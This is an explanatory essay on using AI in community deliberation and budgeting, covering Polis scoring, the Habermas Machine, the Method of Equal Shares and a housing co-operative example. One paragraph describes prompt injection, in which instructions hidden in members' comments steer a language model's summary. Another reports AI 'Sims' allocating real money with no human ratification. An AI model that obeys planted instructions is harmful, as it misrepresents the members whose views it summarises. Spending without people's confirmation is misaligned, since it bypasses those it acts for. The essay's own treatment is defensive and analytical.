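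Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether Uber should be allowed to operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and they split into one group for Uber and one against. But both groups agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should regulate the business fairly. According to Small and colleagues, a conventional poll with fixed questions could easily have missed much of this.

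Polis handles questions of priority poorly, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, which is a serious weakness when drawing up a budget. A household can agree that the co-operative should have both a second lift and a play area, but Polis doesn't prompt it to choose which should come first. Organisers usually pass the results to stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers, who have to settle that question in further discussion.

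### Why the rule decides the winner

Suppose all 400 households vote on two statements, and the opinion groups happen to be the families and the older residents. Statement X is "Build the play area this year." Statement Y is "Make the paths and entrances easier for prams and walking frames."

| | Families who agree | Older residents who agree | All households | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
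| X | 216 of 240 | 40 of 160 | 256 (64%) | 217/242 × 41/162 ≈ 0.23 |
| Y | 144 of 240 | 104 of 160 | 248 (62%) | 145/242 × 105/162 ≈ 0.39 |

X wins if the co-operative counts supporters, and Y wins easily if it uses the Polis score. Counting supporters treats every household alike, while the Polis score multiplies the two groups' rates of support, which favours statements that do reasonably well in both. The Polis score suits a proposal that everyone will have to live with, but choosing the rule is a decision about fairness, and members should make it before voting starts. If the board chose the rule afterwards, it would be choosing between X and Y.

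The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose votes on the other statements divide the co-operative into 200 households that want to spend its reserves and 200 that want to keep them, with families and older residents spread evenly across both. Each group contains 128 supporters of X and 124 of Y. X scores 129/202 × 129/202, or about 0.41, and Y scores 125/202 × 125/202, or about 0.38. X now wins, although nobody has changed their vote on either statement. According to the documentation, scores can vary significantly with the groups.

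A small group can greatly lower a statement's score. If the software put ten households into their own group and all ten opposed a statement that the other 390 supported, the statement would score about 0.08, well below X. The documentation presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. That is a good reason to examine a low score closely, but not to discard a proposal that 390 households want.

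*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares the Polis score with that of Remesh, a platform on which organisers usually name the groups in advance. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. It would also choose Y, by 60% to 25%, but the two rules don't always agree. For example, two statements might each have 240 supporters. The first is supported by 60% of families and 60% of older residents. The second has 120 supporters in each group, which is 50% of families and 75% of older residents. Remesh ranks the first higher, by 60% to 50%. Polis ranks the second slightly higher, because for a given number of supporters its product is highest when the groups supply equal numbers of them.

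Blair and colleagues tested the rules on approval votes from French presidential elections, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In the 2007 data, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 because of how it had grouped the voters. The method also did badly when votes were missing. When the researchers hid most of the votes and imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking with complete votes. In the published Polis conversations, people cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes, which is within the range where the method did badly. The researchers used their own version of Polis, which groups voters once at the end instead of continually, so the live software might do somewhat better.

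They propose using many groupings instead of one. Each of the other statements splits the members into those who approve of it and those who don't, and a good bridging statement should win approval on both sides of most of these splits. One version of their score takes every pair of a statement's supporters, finds the share of statements on which the two disagree, and adds up these shares. A statement therefore gains most from the support of people who rarely agree about anything else. In the tests with missing votes, this ranking stayed much more stable.

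### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only choose among statements that people have written. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. It works with small groups, in the following steps:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
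3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using the opinion that the participant wrote.
4. The Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Participants read the winning statement and write critiques of it.
6. The first model drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the system again predicts rankings and picks a winner.

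The main experiment took place in the United Kingdom in April and May 2023 with a version of the language model Chinchilla. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports that 5,734 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after merely sharing opinions with one another.

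*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI statements, a modest margin over an even split. It adds that the statements included dissenting views and did not simply follow the majority. Independent replication would make these results more convincing. Both Low and colleagues and Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, still cite the original experiment as evidence of the system's advantage over human mediators.

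Critics have mostly questioned the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own judgements through discussion. Volpe adds that Habermas saw some consensus as a condition for the right kind of discussion to begin, not as something deliberation should be organised to produce. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of aggregation all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that technical solutions can take the politics out of political problems.

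A current model would write better statements than Chinchilla did, but that would not answer these critics. The system's developers partly answer them in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They define common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it, and say that the output can also be a clear account of a disagreement. For the co-operative, "We agree that the building must be easier to move around in, but disagree about whether the lift comes before the play area" would be much more useful than "We all want a welcoming home."

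A different problem with the third step is that the votes that choose the winner are predictions, not votes participants have cast. This does little harm in a small group, because the participants read the statement straight away and can object. Four hundred households would need about 40 groups of ten. Somebody would still have to combine the 40 resulting statements, and most households would never have seen most of them.

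### A short list in proportion

A community could publish a short list of statements that represents its groups in proportion to their size, instead of reducing its views to one statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) gives a rough definition of proportionality for a list of k statements. If a group makes up at least m/k of the participants and agrees on m statements, then it should support at least m of the k statements on the list.

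The co-operative's older residents are 160 of 400 households, or two fifths. If they agree on two statements, they are entitled to two places on a list of five. The families, who are three fifths, are entitled to three. One way to find such a list is to give each household 1 point for the first statement on it that the household supports, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and to choose the list with the most points. Suppose every family supports all the families' statements and none of the older residents', and the reverse holds for older residents:

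| Families' statements | Older residents' statements | Points | Households with at least one statement they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 548 | 240 |
| 4 | 1 | 660 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 680 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 653 | 400 |

The proportional list gets the most points. The last column shows another goal Grossi discusses, giving as many people as possible at least one statement they support. That goal protects small minorities, but under it a list with one statement for the older residents counts the same as a list with two.

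Generative social choice extends the idea to statements that nobody has written yet. Low and colleagues credit Fish and colleagues with introducing its guarantees of representation. A language model writes statements that a given number of people would rate highly, and predicts how highly any one person would rate any statement. With 400 households and five statements, each statement should represent 80 households. The model scores a statement by the lowest rating it would get from the 80 households that like it most, and first looks for the statement with the highest score. The procedure then assigns those 80 households to that statement and repeats the search among the remaining 320, until it has five statements.

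The formal guarantee applies to groups large enough to deserve a statement of their own. With n people and k statements, that means groups of at least n/k people. The procedure assigns each person to a statement on the list, dividing people as equally as possible among the statements. It then guarantees that, for any rating r, no such group would all rate the same other statement at least r while each rating their assigned statement below r. In the co-operative, no 80 households could all rate the same missing statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

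This is a stronger guarantee than Polis or the Habermas Machine provides, but it depends on the model performing both tasks well. If the model misjudges what older residents want, the proof applies to the views the model attributed to them, not their actual views. The list also only describes opinion. Its five statements don't set a budget, and a fair list doesn't ensure that the money is divided fairly, which requires separate rules.

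### How a synthesis fails

Bland consensus is the failure that is easiest to mistake for success. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, wrote a policy on AI safety. Every deliberation ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the result. Disagreement returned when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A statement that everyone accepts but that rules nothing out is a sign of bland consensus. If "We should invest in the whole community" is compatible with funding the lift, the play area or neither, the households have not yet agreed on what to fund. Asking them for amounts in euros usually brings the disagreement back.

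**Missing members** are easy to spot by comparing the participants with the membership list. Suppose 120 families vote but only 20 older households do, and each group supports X and Y at the same rates as before. X now leads by 81% to 61% overall, although its true lead is two percentage points. The Polis scores hardly change, at 0.24 for X and 0.38 for Y, because they are calculated from the rates within each group. This doesn't work if so few older residents take part that the software never groups them separately.

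The analysis can also leave out members who took part. In the Uber discussion, only 1,238 of the nearly 2,000 participants remained after moderators removed some comments and the software dropped people with fewer than seven votes. A member who answers only five questions may assume that her votes counted, so the co-operative should tell her that they didn't and report how many households it left out.

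A minority view can disappear when someone filters or summarises the comments. Moderators in the Uber discussion kept 98 of nearly 200 comments. Small and colleagues say that the others were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and concede that Polis relies on moderators who act in good faith. A language model can also lose minority views when someone asks it for the main themes. If eight of the co-operative's 400 households need a ramp, a one-page summary may omit their need. The summary should therefore link every comment to the sentence that covers it, and a person should find out why any comment has no link.

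Under the Polis rule, ten duplicate accounts that always vote the same way might form their own group and sink a proposal, like the ten households above, even if other members outnumber them. Accounts that appear within minutes of each other and vote almost identically are a warning sign, though a family that shares its opinions could look much the same. A co-operative knows its members, so it can guard against duplicates by giving each household one code. This is much harder for an open online forum. Tang, who wrote a paper on the subject with 21 other researchers, warns that swarms of AI agents can now maintain lasting identities and imitate a public that does not exist. Members of a forum might have to vouch for each other in person, which would exclude some real members too.

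Instructions planted in members' comments can distort any synthesis by a language model. A comment about bicycle storage could end with an instruction to ignore complaints about noise, and the model might follow it. Such instructions can't affect Polis's scores, because the software only counts votes. The clearest sign that they have affected a written summary is that removing one comment changes far more than what the summary says about that comment's subject. The co-operative can search for text addressed to the model and have the model process each comment separately before combining them, but neither measure is completely reliable.

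People can also gain influence without breaking any rule. In almost 6,000 simulated budget deliberations, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that simulated people gave their agents. Agents told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers moved the final budget closer to what the people they represented wanted. Agents that spoke later or ran on one particular model also had more influence. If households send their comments through AI systems, the co-operative should at least limit the comments' length and randomize their order.

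The co-operative should not substitute a model's predictions for the views of members who do not reply. If 90 households replied and a model predicted the views of the other 310, the co-operative could report the opinion of all 400, but more than three quarters of it would come from the model. Milder versions of this substitution are already common. Polis fills gaps with the average vote, and Grossi objects that this attributes to participants an attitude they never expressed. The Habermas Machine's predicted rankings do something similar. Predictions can help the co-operative decide whom to ask next, but it should publish them separately from real votes and never add the two together, because the total would count more opinions than there were participants.

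### Checks that members can run

The most direct check is to ask people whether the result states their view. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, does this with individual submissions. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. Some people will confirm a summary without reading it properly, but they can still stop it from being sent.

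When the board checks whether a summary reflects the views of the whole co-operative, it should compare the results for each group. Suppose it draws 48 families and 32 older households at random, in proportion to their numbers, and asks whether the summary states their view fairly. If 40 families and 16 older households say yes, overall approval is a respectable 70%, but it is 83% among families and only 50% among older households, so the summary should be revised. The board should also ask what is missing, because people may approve of every sentence in a summary that leaves out what they care about most.

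The co-operative could also repeat the synthesis, as it would repeat its test requests before accepting a model update. The order in which the model reads the comments can matter too, so the co-operative could run the summary ten times, shuffling the comments each time. If easier entrances appear in all ten versions and the second lift in only six, whether members hear about the lift depends partly on chance. Leaving out a random tenth of the comments each time would also show whether a few of them have an unusual effect. These tests are easy to run, but they only measure stability, and a model that overlooks the eight households who need a ramp may overlook them every time.

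Before the real consultation, the co-operative could test the system by writing 100 comments, including three that ask for a ramp and two that contain instructions to the system. It could then check whether the summary includes the request for a ramp and whether the system ignored the instructions. The co-operative would have to write a new test each year, because whoever adjusts the system could otherwise adjust it to pass.

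### Should members be able to repeat the calculation?

Grossi doubts that language models should carry out the central steps of a high-stakes deliberation. Grossi argues that democratic decisions must be transparent, meaning that people can easily repeat the process that led to the outcome. A language model's answer comes from a computation with up to trillions of hidden parameters, which nobody can repeat in practice, even if they know the random numbers the model used. A community can't properly justify a result to people who can't reproduce it. It should therefore perhaps prefer a simpler algorithm, even if a language model does the job better, unless the decisions are frequent and low-stakes.

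The X and Y example shows the appeal of this view. Any member with the vote totals and a calculator can confirm that X scores 0.23 and Y 0.39. A member who dislikes the result can object specifically to the rule or to the groups, and the co-operative could answer the objection. If a language model wrote a summary instead, a member who disliked it could ask for another, but a different summary wouldn't show which one was right.

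The argument has limits, though. A co-operative that ran an open model on its own computer could keep the settings fixed and often get the same text again, but members would still not know why the model had written it. A repeatable algorithm may also be a bad one. The method that put Bayrou 11th out of 12 would do so again for anyone who used the same votes and settings. Its advantage is that Blair and colleagues could find the fault, trace it to the grouping and propose a replacement.

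Vote-counting algorithms also can't write a budget. The co-operative could use a published rule, agreed by members in advance, to choose between members' views, and use the language model only for drafting. Each household would get one code and vote on short statements. The model would turn the highest-scoring statements into a draft with amounts in euros, and the 80 randomly chosen households would check it before it went to the meeting.

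For the results to be fully reproducible, the co-operative would have to publish the table of votes, but among 400 neighbours a row of votes can identify a person even without a name. For example, people would easily recognise the one resident who agreed with every statement about ramps. The co-operative could instead publish the totals for each group and let two elected scrutineers, one from the families and one from the older residents, rerun the rest of the analysis.

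## Dividing a common budget

Once the co-operative knows which projects its households want, it has to decide which ones to pay for, because €100,000 won't cover them all. An AI system could estimate what each project would cost and whom it would help, apply a rule for choosing projects that members have already adopted, or choose the rule itself, which involves most of the political judgement.

Suppose four projects are on the ballot, each costing €30,000. All 240 families vote for the play area (A1) and two other family projects (A2 and A3). All 160 older households vote only for the second lift (B1). Communities that let residents vote on a budget usually fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Under that rule, the co-operative funds A1, A2 and A3, and 40% of households get nothing they voted for. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each household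 control of an equal part of the budget, and the lift replaces one of the family projects.

| | Most votes | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2, B1 |
| Money spent | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Households with at least one funded project they back | 240 | 400 |
| Funded projects each household backs, added up over all households | 720 | 640 |

The votes and costs are the same in both columns, so whoever chose the rule decided whether the older residents would get their lift. Both results are correct under their own rules, but funding by most votes satisfies more wishes in total, while Equal Shares leaves nobody out. An AI system could calculate both results instantly, but the calculation doesn't show which aim the co-operative should have.

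Members should choose the rule for dividing the budget themselves, as with the rule for ranking statements, and they should do so in advance, ideally before anyone has proposed a project. Choosing early helps only a little, because the families already know they are the majority. The co-operative could therefore also require a majority within each group, as it might for a system that drafts the budget.

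### How Equal Shares works

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, proposed the rule, which needs no AI. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the procedure for ballots on which voters simply mark the projects they back:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Remove any project whose supporters could not pay for it with what they have left.
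3. Pick the remaining project with the most votes. A voter who has nothing left doesn't count, and one who can pay only part of an equal share counts as a fraction of a vote.
4. Split the project's cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no affordable project remains.

In the co-operative, each household starts with €250. The three family projects tie at 240 votes, so the rule needs a tie-break, such as a lottery. If A1 comes first and A2 second, each family pays €125 for each of them and has nothing left, so A3's count falls from 240 votes to zero. Each older household pays €187.50 for B1 and keeps €62.50, which leaves €10,000 unspent in total.

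Costs are harder to split when some supporters have already spent most of their share. Suppose five people back a €50 project, but two of them have only €5 left each. Those two pay €5 each, and the other three pay €13.33 each. Each of the two counts as 5/13.33, or 0.375, of a vote, so the project has 3.75 votes.

Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, give a more general form, which also works when voters award points. A project of cost c is affordable at price q if

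c = min(q·u₁, b₁) + min(q·u₂, b₂) + … + min(q·uₙ, bₙ)

Here uᵢ is the value of the project to voter i, and bᵢ is the money that voter has left. Each supporter pays q per unit of value, or all the money they have left if that is less. The method funds the project with the lowest q first.

The members still have to decide how to measure value, because this can change which projects are funded. A supplier could otherwise make the choice in the code without the members knowing. Suppose 200 households back a €48,000 roof garden, and 90 of them also back €9,000 worth of bicycle racks. If each project is worth 1 to every household that backs it, the racks come first, because they cost €100 per supporter and the garden costs €240. The 200 households then have €41,000 left, which is too little for the garden. If a project's value is its cost in euros, which gives the same result as the five steps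 above, the garden comes first because it has more votes. Its supporters then can't afford the racks.

The method's main guarantee, extended justified representation, applies in its simplest form when all members of a group back the same set of projects and the group's share of the budget could pay for that set. For at least one member, the number of funded projects she backs must then be at least the number in the set. The older households control €40,000 and agree on a €30,000 lift, so the lift must win. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) calls Equal Shares the only known rule that gives this guarantee for such ballots and that a computer can always calculate in a practical amount of time.

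The guarantee protects only groups that agree on what to fund. If 80 older households wanted the lift and the other 80 wanted ramps that cost the same, each half would control €20,000 and couldn't afford its project. The method would leave €40,000 unspent. If the co-operative then spent it on the project with the most votes, A3 would win and the older residents would again get nothing.

### What to do with the remainder

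The method often leaves money unspent. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that the method spent only 60–70% of the budget in simulations with voting data from Warsaw. The main cause was people who voted for very few projects, since the method can't spend their shares if those projects lose. When the simulations counted only people who had voted for at least eight projects, spending rose above 90%.

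The standard remedy is to give every voter a larger share on paper and run the calculation again, raising the share until no further project fits or the next increase would exceed the budget. Suppose each of the four projects cost €33,000 instead of €30,000. With shares of €250, the families could afford only one project and the older residents the lift, leaving €34,000 unspent. With shares of €275, the families could afford two, and total spending would be €99,000. But if shares have to rise a lot, some voters end up spending much more than others, and the method loses some of its fairness.

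The remedy can't help with the €10,000 in the original example, because the only project left costs €30,000. The co-operative could put the money towards a project with a flexible budget, as Chicago did when it used part of a budget to fill potholes. It could also save the money for next year, but the whole €10,000 comes from older households' shares. If the co-operative divided next year's €110,000 equally, each household would get €275, and the families would control €6,000 of what the older residents had left. Carrying over each household's own balance would avoid this.

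### Results from cities

Cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland used Equal Shares between 2023 and 2025, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). The best-documented case is Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people, which used it in 2023 to divide roughly 50,000 francs. The city itself chose the rule, as *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) notes, drawing on a laboratory experiment. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025), by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, who helped to design the process, reports that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects, each dividing ten points among at least three.

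Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual rule of funding the most popular first would have funded 7. Five districts had more winning projects than they would have had under the usual rule, and none had fewer. But the third most popular project, a "Wild bees' paradise", was not funded. It would have taken 40% of the budget, and the voters who gave it points, about 34% of the total, started with only about 34% of the money.

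The same thing happened in two Polish towns, where the second most popular project lost under Equal Shares. In Świecie, that project needed 36.6% of the budget and 24.4% of voters approved it. Equal Shares funded 17 projects there instead of 9. In Wieliczka, the project needed 10% of the budget and 8.9% of voters approved it. Equal Shares funded 30 projects there instead of 23.

A rule can produce more winning projects by replacing one large project with several small ones, so having more winners isn't automatically better. Pournaras and colleagues also measure how well a result represents voters partly by counting projects, which favours Equal Shares. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recalculated 35 Amsterdam budgets and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness studied, but with slightly lower total satisfaction. The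 co-operative's fall from 720 to 640 is the same kind of loss.

In Aarau, 45% of the voters surveyed thought Equal Shares was the fairer rule before the vote, and 89% thought so afterwards. But only 41% found it fair that the method makes popular projects hard to fund. People may have liked the winning projects more than the principle behind the method, so they might stop supporting it in a year when it kept something they wanted from being funded.

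Winterthur, another Swiss city, let residents shape the rule. A foundation there invites residents, drawn by lot, to distribute money for culture. Yang and Scheurer describe how 38 of them agreed on eight criteria in 2025 and voted on how much each should count. Small groups then judged the proposals against the criteria. The method assigned virtual money to these group judgements, in addition to each person's individual share. In total, 43 of 121 proposals received 378,901 francs. People who judge proposals as well as voting for their favourites can take account of residents who aren't taking part. But the rule has more settings, and somebody has to decide how much of the money follows the groups' judgements.

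### An AI that designed a rule people voted for

Some researchers want computers to choose the rule through automated mechanism design, in which a search algorithm looks for rules that lead to good results even when everyone acts selfishly (*Social Environment Design*, 2024). The best-known attempt to have people vote on the result is *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022).

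Participants played an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one player received ten coins, and the other three received equal amounts of at most ten coins each. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund then grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the four players.

Each of the familiar rules has a weakness. If players share the fund equally, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so each does better by leaving the others to contribute. If players get back 1.6 times what they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the richer player remains richer. A third rule, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. Suppose one player has ten coins, the other three have two each, and all of them put in everything. The fund grows to 25.6 coins and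 each player receives 6.4. The richer player has lost 3.6 coins by contributing and soon learns to contribute less.

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a more popular rule. They first recorded people playing the game and used the data to train neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted. The system then tested rules on these virtual players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. Next, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a further, paid round. The researchers added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

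The resulting rule won 66.2% of votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against returns in proportion to contributions, and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When starting wealth was most unequal, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded people for giving a large part of their money, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of theirs.

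The researchers also trained a version on virtual players that only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid most of the fund to the three poorer ones, who could outvote the richer player. The richer player stopped contributing, and everybody lost money. 57.2% of participants preferred the rule based on human behaviour.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this experiment democratic. They describe it as economics coupled with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. Democracy also needs leaders whom voters can replace, organisations that represent different parts of the public, and debate in which people may change their minds. A system that adds up preferences takes them as given. They worry that using the word "democratic" loosely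 will make government by experts, or by the companies that own the technology, look more democratic than it is.

The objection is strong against letting such a system choose the co-operative's rule. If its only goal were to win votes, it would have good reason to recommend funding by most votes, since the families get three projects that way and only two under Equal Shares. In the game, the richer player could restrain the majority by refusing to contribute, but the older households can't do this because they have to pay their €250 whatever happens. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities and suggest building protections into the system's goal. They also reject "AI government" and present their work as a way to develop policies for elected people to carry out. Using the system this way would answer much of the criticism, because members could debate its suggestion and reject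 it.

Later work extends the approach, but people still have to choose the goal. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that design auctions, taxes and redistribution. One of these, the AI Economist, set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Suppose one tax policy gives productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, and another gives 80 and 0.7. The second wins by 56 to 50. If the formula squared productivity, the first would win by 5,000 to 4,480. The researchers made the most political decision when they wrote the formula, before the system started learning.

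### The Simocracy fund

At the Agent Village trial in June 2026, AI systems divided real money. Residents used a platform called Simocracy to create personas, known as Sims, each with a written statement of values and a speaking style. Simocracy's *What came next* (2026) estimates that the statement takes five minutes to write. There were 82 Sims and 35 proposals, including a sauna, filament for 3D printers and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. The Sims allocated $1,000 in each of ten rounds.

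In each round, every participating Sim wrote down its reasoning and drew a value curve for each proposal, showing how much good it expected from each additional amount of money. An optimiser called the S-Process, which a fund for AI safety grants also uses, combined the curves and gave out the money in small amounts, each to the proposal where it would add the most value.

Suppose the combined curves value successive $100 steps at 10, 8, 4 and 1 for the filament, and at 7, 6, 5 and 4 for the sauna. With $500 to spend, the optimiser funds the first two steps for the filament, worth 10 and 8, and the first three for the sauna, worth 7, 6 and 5, so the filament gets $200 and the sauna $300. This has an advantage over a yes-or-no vote because it allows for a project that needs some money but not much more.

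However, value curves do not guarantee a proportional result. If the co-operative gave every household a Sim and added the curves together, the larger group would have the advantage, as it does when a system adds utilities with equal weights. A Sim that doubled all its numbers would also double its influence, unless the optimiser put everyone's curves on a common scale.

Simocracy's presentation promises that the Sim does the reading and then "You confirm". Kosters and colleagues report that in the village, people did not confirm the final allocation before the public ledger recorded it. The residents had written the Sims' values and could read their reasons, but the allocation did not require anyone's agreement. One owner said their Sim had voted much as they would have, and another corrected one of their Sim's votes, but neither comment gave the Sims permission to spend the money.

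The sums were small and the village was an experiment, so the lack of ratification probably did little harm. Kosters and colleagues conclude that more consequential decisions would need ratification, along with rules on who gets a seat, how people can withdraw and when a Sim must stand aside. There was also a conflict of interest, because GainForest, which runs Simocracy, published a proposal for money to hold the platform's launch event in the village. Whether or not that proposal was funded, a community should not let a platform's operator apply to a fund that the platform divides.

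### Agreement with past votes

Before trusting an AI system to vote on spending, a community might test it on past decisions. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DAO-AI* with 3,383 proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations, where votes usually count in proportion to the member's share of the organisation's tokens. Their agent read each proposal, looked up similar ones, and examined the forum discussion and the state of the vote. It then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth.

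The agent's choice matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, while the average human voter was on the winning side 76.6% of the time. The agent still matched 91.7% of outcomes when it saw neither the discussion nor the votes, so it wasn't merely following the count. But most of the proposals were easy to predict, since the winning option had on average 94% of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

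A high score shows that a system can predict what an organisation usually decides, which could help sort routine proposals from those that need attention. It doesn't show that the decisions were good. In the co-operative, a program that always backed the families' projects would match every past majority vote, but the older residents would never get anything.

Capponi and colleagues also compared the agent's choices with market reactions. For most types of proposal, the token's price rose after about half of the decisions the agent supported, much as it did after the organisations' own decisions. They take this as evidence that the agent's choices made economic sense. But the agent had mostly chosen the same options as the voters, so similar results were almost inevitable. The test is least informative about close votes, the ones where a second opinion might matter.

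### Gaming and wrong estimates

Applicants adapt to the rule a community uses. When Zurich funded the projects with the most votes in 2021, many applicants asked for the maximum of 10,000 francs, according to Pournaras and colleagues. Under that rule, asking for more does little to hurt an applicant's chances. Equal Shares gives applicants a reason to keep costs down, but also a reason to understate them.

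Suppose the people behind A1, A2 and A3 each claim a cost of €20,000 instead of the true €30,000. Every family can now pay €83.33 for each project, so all three win, and the lift wins too. The four projects add up to €90,000 on paper but really cost €120,000, €20,000 more than the co-operative has. An honest underestimate would have the same effect. An overestimate could be just as harmful, because if the estimate for the lift were above €40,000, the older residents could not afford it.

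Estimating costs is therefore not entirely neutral, and applicants shouldn't do it alone. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) notes that in participatory budgeting, citizens usually propose projects with their own cost estimates. In Aarau, 3 of the 17 winning projects could not go ahead, mainly because of feasibility and cost. Two of the three would also have won under the usual rule, so Equal Shares was not the main cause.

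An AI system could help by comparing each claim with past invoices and estimating a range of costs instead of a single figure. The co-operative should record the system's estimates and the final bills separately for each group's projects. If the system regularly overestimated the cost of the projects older residents asked for, it would be taking money from them without a vote.

An applicant can also split an expensive project into stages. The bees' paradise cost 40% of Aarau's budget, which its supporters could not afford, but they might have afforded half of it. The following year they could have asked for the rest, and voters would have found it hard to leave the meadow half finished. Applicants should therefore have to state the full cost of anything they propose in stages.

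If an AI system scores the applications, applicants will tailor their writing to it. Exchequer, an anonymous demonstration of an AI treasurer, is designed to treat every application as untrusted text and to have several validators repeat each judgement until they agree. The demonstration showed no funded applications, so it is evidence of a design but not of how well the design works. Repetition would catch random errors, but a well-written exaggeration could mislead every validator. Under Equal Shares, the wording of an application can still influence voters and the system's cost estimate, but it doesn't directly affect the calculation.

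The best protection is probably to repeat the calculation with firm prices. The co-operative should get firm quotes for the winning projects before it signs any contracts. If a quote exceeds the estimate by more than, say, 10%, it should run Equal Shares again with the same votes and the new price. In the example with understated costs, the co-operative would learn from the quotes that the true cost was €30,000, A3 would no longer win, and spending would fit within the budget.

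## Explaining decisions to the community

Under Equal Shares, the co-operative pays for a lift that 160 households voted for and turns down a family project, A3, that 240 households voted for. Many of the families will ask why. If the only answer is that the AI system worked it out, they can't tell a fair result from a mistake.

### What an explanation has to contain

A public explanation should state the decision, the rule the co-operative applied, the evidence, the objections it considered, who could have decided otherwise, and how to appeal. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tests each item on such a list by removing it and asking what a reader can no longer do. The reader should be able to explain the decision, know what it applies to, reproduce it and challenge it. Without the rule, a family can't tell whether A3 lost for lack of votes or lack of money. Without the votes and costs,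 nobody can repeat the calculation. If the notice doesn't name the people who could have decided otherwise, members won't know whom to persuade next year.

As a participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of people's views on automated decisions, said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that people can use information that isn't really an explanation, such as how uncertain a system was. If the estimate for the lift was €30,000, give or take €12,000, a family could object that the true cost might exceed the €40,000 that the older households control.

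The explanation should be written when the decision is made. Brandes recounts that courts in the United States judge a public agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those reasons later but may not add new ones. The co-operative needs the same rule even more, because a language model can write a plausible new reason for an old decision in seconds.

A duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee useful ones. EU law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and many of these statements go into a public database. Brandes had a language model grade 25 of them, from 25 platforms, and then checked its grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A complete record can also be false, and although software can find an empty field, it can't detect an invented reason from the record alone.

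### Who can demand an explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations first to the whole community, although it seems natural to direct them to the person who lost something. Like the publicity argument about officials' reasons, this argument depends on members being able to check how others use authority, but it starts from power. One person's power over others threatens their freedom, their equality and their control of their common life. To answer that threat, the powerful must have the community's authorisation and stay within the limits it has set. Members don't really have control if they can't tell whether this is happening, and all of them need to be able to check because all of them granted the authority.

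Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot tell a constable from a busybody, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

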